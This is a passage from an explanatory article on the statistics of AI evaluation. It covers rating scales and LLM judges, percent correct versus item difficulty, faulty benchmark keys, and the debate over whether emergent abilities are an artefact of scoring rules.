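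Real ratings can produce such reversals too. In a 2018 blog post, *Don't treat ordinal data as metric*, Kruschke fitted both kinds of model to the star ratings of 30 films, and the two rankings differed considerably. The ordered-probit model also matched the actual share of ratings at each star level much more closely.

### When averages are good enough

Other researchers have tested t-tests on rating data and found few problems. De Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, defined 14 distributions of five-point ratings, from nearly all 5s to a split between 1s and 5s. They drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each of 98 combinations and compared the t-test with the Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon test, which uses only the order of the ratings. Both tests had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, and when both samples came from the same distribution, neither test exceeded that rate by more than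 3 percentage points. In most combinations, the two tests were also about equally good at detecting real differences. Simulations in *Investigation Into the Effects of Using Normal Distribution Theory Methodology* (2020) also supported t-tests for patients' ratings of their own health.

There were exceptions. With 200 ratings in each sample, de Winter and Dodou compared a distribution with many 5s and a fair number of 1s (mean 3.70) with one of mostly 3s and 4s (mean 3.54). The t-test missed the difference 71% of the time, and the rank test only 9%. Fayers (2011), in *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions*, makes the general point that such tests are robust mainly against false alarms, and that a badly chosen test can still miss many real effects.

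These results don't contradict Liddell and Kruschke, because the two sides define a false alarm differently. De Winter and Dodou drew both samples from one distribution, so the true share of each category was the same in both groups, and no change to the numbers assigned to the categories could make the groups' true means differ. Liddell and Kruschke's false alarms concern groups like W and X, whose ratings differ but whose mean quality is the same. A t-test correctly shows that W's average rating is higher than X's, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that W's mean quality is higher.

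A higher average rating is still a fair guide to quality if the higher-scoring model also has at least as large a share of ratings at or above each category as the other model. This is the dominance condition for comparing means. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues recommend checking it before comparing averages in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (2022). In one invented example, students report more sadness than Marines on average, but 30% of the Marines are always sad, compared with 20% of the students. Neither a t-test nor a rank test would reveal this, because both reduce each group to one typical value. The case for an ordinal model is stronger when systems differ in consistency, when many ratings are at one end of the scale, or when someone wants to compare the sizes of gains.

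A weakness of the ordered-probit model is that it depends on the bell curve. Kaiser and Lepinteur report that Bond and Lang (2019) found that results from ordered-probit models can be reversed, much as results from averages can. Stretching the lower part of the quality scale would give Z's worst responses more weight and could put its mean, though not its median, below W's. The model therefore supports the claim that Z is better on average less strongly than the claim that Z's typical response is better than W's.

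Even the median becomes a guess when more than half of the ratings are 5s, since the data don't show how far above the last cut-point those responses are. A reader raised a similar doubt about another of Kruschke's posts, *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), in which the two methods ranked a pair of films in opposite orders. The reader observed that the second film had essentially swapped some of the first film's 1s for 4s, yet the ordered-probit model gave it the lower mean. If that were the only difference, the second film would have the higher mean under any increasing set of labels, and the model's ranking would be hard to accept. Kruschke had already written in the same discussion that the mean should not be the only guide to a film's quality, because the spread shows how consistently viewers liked it.

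### How AI judges use their scales

AI judges often use only a few of the available scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had language models grade essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written reasons were coherent legal analyses. Its average over a larger set of 150 scores was 5.03, close to the middle of a range it hardly used. Another judge used scores from 4 to 10 and averaged 6.33 on the essays both graded. Haiku's average is in effect a count of how many essays passed, with 3.5 meaning fail and 7.5 meaning pass.

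More points on a scale don't necessarily lead an AI judge to make finer distinctions. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), language models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on scales with 3 to 21 points, and the scores bunched at midpoints and whole numbers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used GPT-5 to score responses from 0 to 100. Two responses to the same prompt got identical scores 67% of the time, and at least two responses tied for the top score 99% of the time.

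Evaluators can also ask a judge for the same judgement on a different scale. Changing the scale from 1-to-5 to 0-to-1 alters only the zero and the unit, so it should make no difference if the scores form an interval scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) tested this by changing only the numbers in the judge's instructions and converting the scores to a common 100-point range. Across the alternative scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the five-point score by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding may explain some smaller differences, since neighbouring marks on a five-point scale are 20 or 25 points apart. But the averages changed too, and one shifted range lowered the result on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, by 7.5 points.

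Adding a constant to every label can change how well a judge agrees with people. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared scales of 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7 for rating the coherence of summaries. Most judges agreed best with people on the 1-to-5 scale, but Llama 3.1 8B did best on 3 to 7. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales across six benchmarks and found the closest agreement between judges and people on 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10. These results can help people choose a scale, but good agreement with people doesn't make the steps between scores equal.

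Judges also differ in how generous they are. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) averaged the scores of two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, over 2,070 records of AI systems at work. On one 1-to-5 rating, Gemini's average was 0.134 lower than Qwen's, but their average scores for each system had a correlation of 0.98. A constant difference in generosity cancels when both judges grade every system. If Qwen graded one system and Gemini another, the first would score about 0.13 higher just because of the difference between judges.

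### Probability-weighted scores

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each option, and evaluators can use these probabilities to calculate a weighted average. If a judge gives a 60% probability to 3 and 40% to 4 for one response, the weighted score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. Another response with 90% on 3 and 10% on 4 gets 3.1. Both responses would get a 3 if evaluators used the most likely number, so weighting can break many of the ties that bunching creates.

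In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), probability-weighted scores matched or beat ordinary scores on a ten-point scale, with average accuracy up to 5 percentage points higher. When evaluators can't access a judge's probabilities, they can ask it for a score several times. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combined repeated scores by their mean, median and most common value, and compared each with the single score to which the judge assigned the highest probability. The mean correlated best with human ratings for every judge.

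This is awkward for Stevens' rule, which would permit the median but forbid the mean. The mean keeps evidently useful information about how close the judge was to choosing a neighbouring category. But the human ratings in such a test usually carry the same equally spaced labels, so a high correlation with them cannot show that the steps between labels are equal differences in quality. A judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 gets a weighted score of 3, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 3. Relabelling 5 as 7 gives the two judges different scores, as it did for models A and B.

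### Pairwise choices and checklists

Evaluators can avoid numbers by showing the judge two responses and asking which is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good* compared this method with separate 0-to-100 scores on 7,000 pairs, using GPT-5 for both. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score although one was better by the reference standard. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, it detected many differences that its scores had missed. It chose one response 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate.

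*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews the drawbacks of pairwise judging. Judges may favour whichever response comes first, so evaluators often run each pair in both orders. Comparing every pair among 100 responses in both orders takes 9,900 judgements, against 100 for separate scores. Pairwise judges are also more easily swayed by length and tone, and their choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Pairwise choices also give only an order, unless evaluators use a statistical model to turn them into ratings.

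Pairwise judging is also not always better at ordering. *Likert or Not* (2025) found that, across ten datasets and four models, scoring documents separately on an 11-point scale was competitive with ranking a whole list by relevance. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers gave results closer to human scores than rating them separately did. That advantage disappeared after an adjustment for how high or low each method tended to score, so the comparisons had placed papers better on the scale without ordering them better. Pairwise choice seems most useful when separate scores tie, as GPT-5's did, and less useful when a judge already spreads its scores out.

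A checklist, or rubric, replaces one overall rating with many yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a medical answer tells the patient to seek urgent care. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, has 48,562 such criteria written by physicians, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *Prosa* (2026), a test of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, scores a model by the percentage of all criteria it meets. This avoids assuming that the steps between rating categories are equal. But it counts every criterion equally, however important, so a chat with ten criteria has twice the influence of a chat with five.

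People and AI judges agree fairly well on yes-or-no questions. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests systems that search for information and write reports, measured this agreement by macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with two options, and about 0.20 lower when "partly met" was added as a third. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. Part of the drop would happen anyway, because random guessing among equally common categories scores 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

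Checklists can still be biased. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges agreed with human experts on 89–98% of the criteria the experts considered unmet, but on only 22–49% of those they considered met. Suppose a judge passes 35% of the criteria that are really met and 5% of those that are not. A response that meets 80 criteria out of 100 gets an expected score of 29, and one that meets 40 gets 17. The first has met twice as many criteria, but its score is only 1.7 times as high. A response that meets 60 gets 23, halfway between 17 and 29. If the judge makes errors at the same rates for every system, we can therefore compare differences between scores but not ratios.

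## Percent correct and the difficulty of the questions

Many tests avoid ratings by asking questions whose answers a program or a person can check. Evaluators record the results in a table with a row for each AI system and a column for each question, usually entering 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls this table the response matrix. A system's accuracy, or percent correct, is the average of its row.

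Accuracy is on a ratio scale, like the number of correct answers it is calculated from, but only for systems that were given the same questions. On LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, older models attempted 713 or 880 problems while newer ones attempted all 1,055, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. A score of 60% for an older model is therefore a percentage of a different set of problems than the same score for a newer one.

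### Accuracy as an average over difficulties

Accuracy depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the model's ability. An equation shows how:

A(θ) = (1/n) × [s(θ − b₁) + s(θ − b₂) + … + s(θ − bₙ)]

Here A(θ) is the expected accuracy of a model with ability θ, n is the number of questions, and b₁ to bₙ are their difficulties. A question's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025). The success curve s, or link function, converts ability minus difficulty into the probability of a correct answer. With the logistic curve, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is 1 unit above the difficulty, and 95% when it is 3 units above.

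Accuracy depends on both the model's ability, θ, and the difficulties of the test's questions, so the same improvement in ability can raise accuracy by very different amounts on two tests. Suppose a model's θ rises from 0 to 1. On a narrow test, where every question has difficulty 0.5, its accuracy rises from 38% to 62%. On a split test, half the questions have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty +4. The model's success rate rises from 95.3% to 98.2% on the easy half and from 1.8% to 4.7% on the hard half, so its overall accuracy rises only from 48.5% to 51.5%.

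The table follows the model further and adds an "even" test, whose many questions have difficulties spaced evenly from −5 to 5.

| Ability | Narrow test | Split test | Even test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 55.6% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 63.3% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 75.0% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 86.5% | 93.1% |

Ability rises by the same amount in each row, but progress would seem to be slowing down to someone who saw only the narrow test and speeding up to someone who saw only the split test.

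On the even test, accuracy rises almost linearly with ability. Each unit of difficulty contains a tenth of the questions, so each extra unit of ability raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The gains shrink only as ability approaches 5, because few harder questions remain. For accuracy to rise this steadily, the difficulties must cover a wide range as well as be evenly spread. If they ran only from −1 to 1, the even test would behave much like the narrow one.

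Even spacing also assumes a scale on which equal numerical gaps represent equal differences in difficulty. Suppose we replace every ability and every difficulty x with 2 to the power x, and adjust the success curve to match. The model has the same chance on every question as before, but the questions are no longer evenly spaced and accuracy is no longer a straight-line function of ability. Without evidence for one numbering over the other, accuracy on the evenly spaced test is only ordinal, like accuracy on the other two tests.

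The mix of easy and hard questions can even change which model scores higher. All three columns of the table rise because the equation gives each model a single ability, which makes a better model better at every question. But suppose model J answers 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, while model K answers 85% and 40%. If 80% of the questions are easy, J leads by 80% to 76%. If half are easy, K leads by 62.5% to 57.5%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows for such cases by letting each model's success rate vary with difficulty in any way. The gap between two models on a leaderboard is then the average of their gaps at each level of difficulty, weighted by how many questions the benchmark has at that level.

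### Three readings of equal gains

Suppose one model improves from 50% to 55% and another from 90% to 95%. There are at least three ways to compare the gains.

| Reading | 50% to 55% | 90% to 95% | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Up 5 | Up 5 | How many more questions in every 100 does the model get right? |
| Log-odds | Up 0.20 | Up 0.75 | How much did ability rise, if all the questions are equally hard and the logistic curve holds? |
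| Errors | Cut by a tenth | Cut by half | How much more work can the model do for the same number of errors? |

A customer who pays for each correct answer should value a gain from 50 to 55 percent correct as much as a gain from 90 to 95 percent. But the second gain is worth more to a customer whose editor can correct only ten errors a day. The first gain raises the number of answers the editor can handle each day from 20 to about 22, and the second raises it from 100 to 200.

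Percentage points and error rates both describe performance on the questions. Only the log-odds reading describes ability, and it depends on how difficult the questions are. The figures of 0.20 and 0.75 are right for the narrow test. On the even test, the same gains in accuracy require ability to increase by about 0.51 and 0.97. On the split test, they require increases of 1.38 and 0.81. The gain from 50% to 55% requires the larger increase there because a model's ability has to cross most of the empty range between the easy and hard questions before its accuracy reaches 55%.

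### Floors and guessing

Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it hardly distinguishes between weak models. On the narrow test, a rise in ability from −5 to −3 lifts accuracy only from 0.4% to 2.9%, although it is twice as large as the rise that took the model from 38% to 62%. On a short test, a model that can solve some of the questions may also score zero by chance. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 questions. A model that could solve 9.5% of such questions would still have a 5% chance of missing all 30.

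Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because a model can guess. Sun and colleagues add guessing to the success curve:

Probability of success = g + (1 − g) × s(θ − b)

Here g is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% with four options. The formula treats a model as either solving the question or guessing at random, and it leads to the standard correction, (accuracy − g)/(1 − g). With four options, a score of 40% becomes 20% and a score of 70% becomes 60%, so the correction raises the ratio between the two scores from 1.75 to 3.

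The correction for guessing has the form ax + b, so it changes ratios between scores but preserves ratios between gains, provided that all the questions have the same number of options. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, has ten options per question, so its floor is 10%. The correction stretches its scores less than those of a four-option test, so correcting both tests can change which model has the higher average across them.

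The assumption of random guessing is also only approximate. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly half the time, and a model that tends to pick a plausible wrong answer can score below 25%. The corrected score is therefore not exactly the share of questions that the model can answer without guessing.

### Ceilings set by faulty questions

If a test's key contains wrong answers, a model that answers every question correctly scores below 100%. On ArabicMMLU, a test of knowledge in Arabic, wrong keys limit the achievable score to about 96%, according to *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic-language AI model. The model's developers also audited a collection of Arabic benchmarks and removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% of AraDiCE-Culture to 18.2% of MedAraBench. For about half of the removed questions, at least two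 judges blamed a wrong key. The audit examined only questions on which at least one strong model's answer differed from the key, so it missed any faulty question on which all of those models matched the key.

Faulty questions can affect scores substantially. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard questions written by experts. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested eight leading models on the original set and on a checked and revised version. Accuracy was on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answers had been wrong.

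Ceilings distort comparisons of error rates most. Suppose a model improves from 92% to 94% on a test with a ceiling of 96%. Its recorded error rate falls by a quarter, from 8% to 6%. But the faulty key accounts for 4 points of each figure, so the model's real error rate falls by half, from 4% to 2%. Ratios between gains are again safer. If a fixed share of questions always counts as wrong and guessing adds a fixed floor, the recorded score is still a straight-line function of the share of sound questions the model can solve. The biased judge that marked checklists in the previous section had the same effect.

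A model that has learned a benchmark's wrong answers can score above the ceiling, so a higher score can be a sign of a worse measurement. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used results from 114 models on seven benchmarks to find suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had wrong labels or subjective answers, compared with 3% of the others. One leading reward model (a model used to score other models' responses) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, while similar models agreed 38% of the time. Land considers this consistent with the benchmark having leaked into the model's training data, or with its developers having tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

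Faulty scoring can also give credit for wrong answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier audits, including one which found that the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had accepted some incorrect fixes. In another audit, correcting a benchmark for writing database queries changed the ranking of methods.

Removing bad questions can also change the mix of difficulties. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a tool that looks for questions that are badly written, contain shortcuts to the answer or may have leaked into training data. In a test on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, removing the badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did. But as *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out, the remaining questions may differ in content and difficulty from those removed.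 Part of the change in ranking could come from that difference, as it did when models J and K swapped places. A better check would be to repair the questions and test all the models again.

### Difficulty in current benchmarks

Sun and colleagues used an item response model to estimate the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks. For most benchmarks they used 12 AI models of very different strength, and for tests of AI agents they used published results. They placed the easiest question in each benchmark at 0 and the hardest at 1, and calculated how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be evenly spaced. This average distance was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks. It was largest for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at 0.178, and smallest for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, at 0.036.

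An uneven spread of difficulty affects how far a ranking can be trusted, though it is not a fault in itself. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. Suppose the gap between two models' success rates never changes faster than 30 points over the full range of difficulty. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has a distance of 0.164 from an even spread. One model's lead on it can then differ by at most 0.164 × 30 = 4.9 points from its lead on an evenly spaced version, so a 2-point lead might reverse but a 5-point lead would not.

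They suggest even spacing as the default when nobody knows which difficulties matter, and prove that it is the safest choice if the gap between two models could lie anywhere in the range. The proof takes the difficulty scale as given. Stretching one end of the scale would change which tests counted as even, so the default is neutral only if the logistic curve has spaced the difficulties correctly. The easiest and hardest questions also set the ends of the range, so a single extreme question can change the result for the whole benchmark.

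Many benchmarks also have gaps. In 8 of the 25, at least a tenth of the difficulty range contained no questions. The five largest gaps in the 2024 AIME covered half its range, as one might expect with 30 questions, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had a single gap of 0.165. In the worst case, a model improves only on problems whose difficulty falls inside a gap, and its score doesn't change, however often evaluators repeat the test. But under the logistic curve, a more able model does better on every question, so a gap makes progress look small without hiding it entirely, as on the split test.

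Sun and colleagues fill such gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions to a chosen difficulty, with people checking the results. They used this method to expand the 2024 AIME from 30 questions to 50. Percentages on the longer test should rise more smoothly as models improve, but they are not comparable with percentages on the original.

These difficulty estimates are based on few test-takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people. Sun and colleagues repeated their estimates 12 times, leaving out a different one of the 12 models each time. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. This shows that the results don't depend heavily on any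 single model, though a different set of 12 could still give different results.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked at individual questions without assuming a logistic curve. They ran six models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 20 times on each question in six benchmarks. They ordered the models by overall performance and fitted a curve to each question's results that could rise or stay level but never fall. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, the curve was flat for 62% of the questions, so the strongest model's lead over the weakest must come entirely from the other 38%. Larger models might do better on some of the flat questions, so the 62% figure is specific to these six models.

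They also flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would easily explain. With three sets of models, they flagged 48% to 58% of the questions in GPQA, a test of advanced science, but only 4% to 8% of those in MATH. Chance should account for flags on no more than about 5%. Some flagged questions had faults in their content or scoring, but a flag doesn't prove a fault, since models may also differ in knowledge. Either way, a single ability number describes results on GPQA less well than results on MATH, and a small lead in accuracy on GPQA is weaker evidence of greater ability than a small lead on MATH.

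Questions can also overlap. If 20 of a test's 100 questions depend on the same trick, a model that learns it may gain up to 20 points. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking built from six benchmarks, and found that answers to some questions remained related even after allowing for the models' general and benchmark-specific abilities. A total score can therefore combine broad ability, skill at one benchmark and repeated credit for similar questions in unknown proportions.

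### When percent correct is the quantity of interest

These problems matter little to someone who cares about completed tasks, like the company choosing between models A and B. If the questions are a fair sample of the work, accuracy estimates the share of the work that the model will complete, and this share is on a ratio scale. The mix of difficulties is then part of what one wants to measure. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the benchmark's difficulties match those of the intended application, and there is no reason to prefer evenly spaced difficulties.

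The tasks have to be a real sample of the domain, though. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) argues that scores are meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the intended domain, and it presents its own scores as observed performance rather than underlying competence. With a random sample, researchers can also calculate a margin of error. For 500 randomly chosen tasks and an accuracy of 80%, the usual 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. This calculation can't correct for bias from choosing tasks because they were easy to grade.

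Benchmark designers often have a good reason not to take a fair sample. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* explains that a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. Under the logistic curve, a question that a model answers correctly half the time gives about five times as much information about its ability as one it answers correctly 95% of the time. A designer who wants to rank the best models will therefore leave out routine tasks, even if they make up most of the work. Such a test may rank models well, but its percentages don't estimate the share of any job that a model can do.

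Even with a fair sample, accuracy counts every task equally. If a job consists of 60 ten-minute tasks and 40 two-hour tasks, and a model completes only the short ones, its accuracy is 60%, but it has done 10 of the job's 90 hours of work, or 11%. An employer who wants to know how much labour the model saves should weight each task by its duration, but an employer who has promised every customer a reply may care more about the 60%.

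## How scoring rules create or hide sudden jumps

On some tests, small language models do no better than chance, and scores rise quickly once models pass a certain size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that extending the trend from smaller models would not predict such abilities.

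One reported example of an emergent ability is simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Whether an ability counts as emergent depends on which smaller models exist. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if developers had trained only large models, nobody could call any of the models' abilities emergent.

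In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. They argued that the models improve steadily, but the rule makes this improvement look like a flat line followed by a steep rise.

### How all-or-nothing scoring works

Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so the chance of getting credit is the product of the 20 step probabilities, p²⁰.

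| Success on each step (p) | Average steps right out of 20 | All of 5 steps right | All of 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16.0 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18.0 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19.0 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 95% | 82% |

Between the last two rows, the average number of correct steps rises by less than one, but the exact-match score rises by 46 percentage points. With n steps, a small gain in p raises the exact-match score by about npⁿ⁻¹ times that gain. With 20 steps, raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the score when p is 0.80 and about 16.5 points when p is 0.99.

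Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to model size through the cross-entropy loss. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct one. In many families of models, the average loss falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters, N. If each step is one token, this gives

loss = (N/c)^α, p = e^(−loss), exact-match score ≈ e^(−n × loss)

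where c is a constant and α is negative. Suppose that the loss falls to a quarter of its value with every tenfold increase in size, from 0.8 to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.0125. The success rate on each step goes from 45% to 82%, 95% and 99%. The exact-match score for 20 steps goes from almost zero to 2%, 37% and 78%.

In this formula, extra steps shift the whole curve towards larger models on a chart with a logarithmic size axis, but do not make it steeper or otherwise change its shape. This is because a model's score on 20 steps equals the one-step score of a model with 20 times the loss. Longer answers look more "emergent" because more of the tested models fall on the flat early part of the curve.

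Small tests can make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. On the 30-question AIME, for example, a weak model may score zero by chance even if its true accuracy is above zero. A gap between the model sizes tested can also make the rise look steeper. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

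Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model makes only one choice. Exact scoring gives it a point if the correct option has the highest probability, however narrow the lead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a threshold τ on a continuous hidden score Z, so that accuracy is the probability that Z exceeds τ. On a single question, a small increase in Z can change the result from 0 to 1. But accuracy on a whole test jumps only if Z crosses τ on many questions at about the same model size, which is more likely when the questions are about equally hard.

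### Three tests of the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored the answers of four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. By exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, remove or replace to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly. They also generated more questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance by exact match. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as pⁿ predicts. With only four model sizes, however, the data could not rule out a sharp change between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

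Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any possible jump, though jumps should show up under most reasonable metrics if abilities really appear suddenly. In a hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This percentage is hard to interpret alone, because metrics that many tasks use will account for many jumps whatever the cause. LaMDA provided more direct evidence. The jumps in its multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when they rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

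The formula used to find possible jumps in BIG-Bench depends on the scale of the scores. It divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical difference between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared difference). Suppose six models have per-step success rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%. The formula gives 4.9 for these rates. It gives 76 for the same models' exact-match scores on a 20-step task, where every step must be right and steps succeed independently.

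Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. In networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps from networks that recognise handwritten characters or digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

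Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match can make many small improvements look like a jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation for jumps, partly because it didn't let anyone predict the model size at which a score would start to rise.

### How smooth scores hide thresholds

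Partial credit can make a large change look small. Suppose a model always gets 19 steps of a 20-step calculation right and always gets the other step wrong because it has never learned it. It scores 95% with partial credit and 0% by exact match. Once it learns that step, both scores are 100%. The partial-credit score rises by only 5 points, although the model has gone from never getting the calculation right to always getting it right.

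The Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the subject. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it a probability of 100% scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, though it is also only guessing. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have come from less confident guessing of this kind.

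Averages over many skills can also hide sudden jumps. A model's training loss is an average over many tokens, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly, as long as it learns them at different times. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked how well a model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences during training. Overall loss fell smoothly while the model improved on different points of grammar at different times. For most of these points, the difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which is a continuous measure, generally rose over the same period as accuracy.

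An average can also create a jump. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first got worse and then better, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. At first these trends cancelled each other, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to climb when performance on easy questions started improving again.

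### Replies to the mirage argument

Users may still need an all-or-nothing score. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. If a company can use only flawless 20-step jobs, a rise in p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises its usable output from 36 to 82 jobs in every 100. A smoother metric would not show this jump in completed work. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. Even so, someone who tracked p could have forecast the company's gain, whereas Wei and colleagues had claimed that such gains were unpredictable.

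Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent steps is false. With a 90% success rate on each of 20 steps, independence gives an exact-match score of 12%. If the model's errors all fall in the same answers, the score is 90%, and if every answer contains at least one error, it is zero. We therefore can't calculate exact-match success from average step accuracy alone. But we can still get the exact chance of a perfect answer, without assuming independence, by multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right given that all the earlier ones were right. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on independence, although the simple formula p²⁰ may not hold without it.

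A stronger objection is that some thresholds remain under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their scores on 12 tests with their training loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of a set of math word problems, models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2.

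For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the correct option, and they still found the threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving each option 25%. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so their evidence shows a point where improvement begins rather than a sudden jump. The threshold value of 2.2 is specific to their training text and how they split it into tokens.

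Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something closer to a sudden jump within single training runs. They studied five small models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and used ten runs of each size with different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighbouring saved versions of the model, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task.

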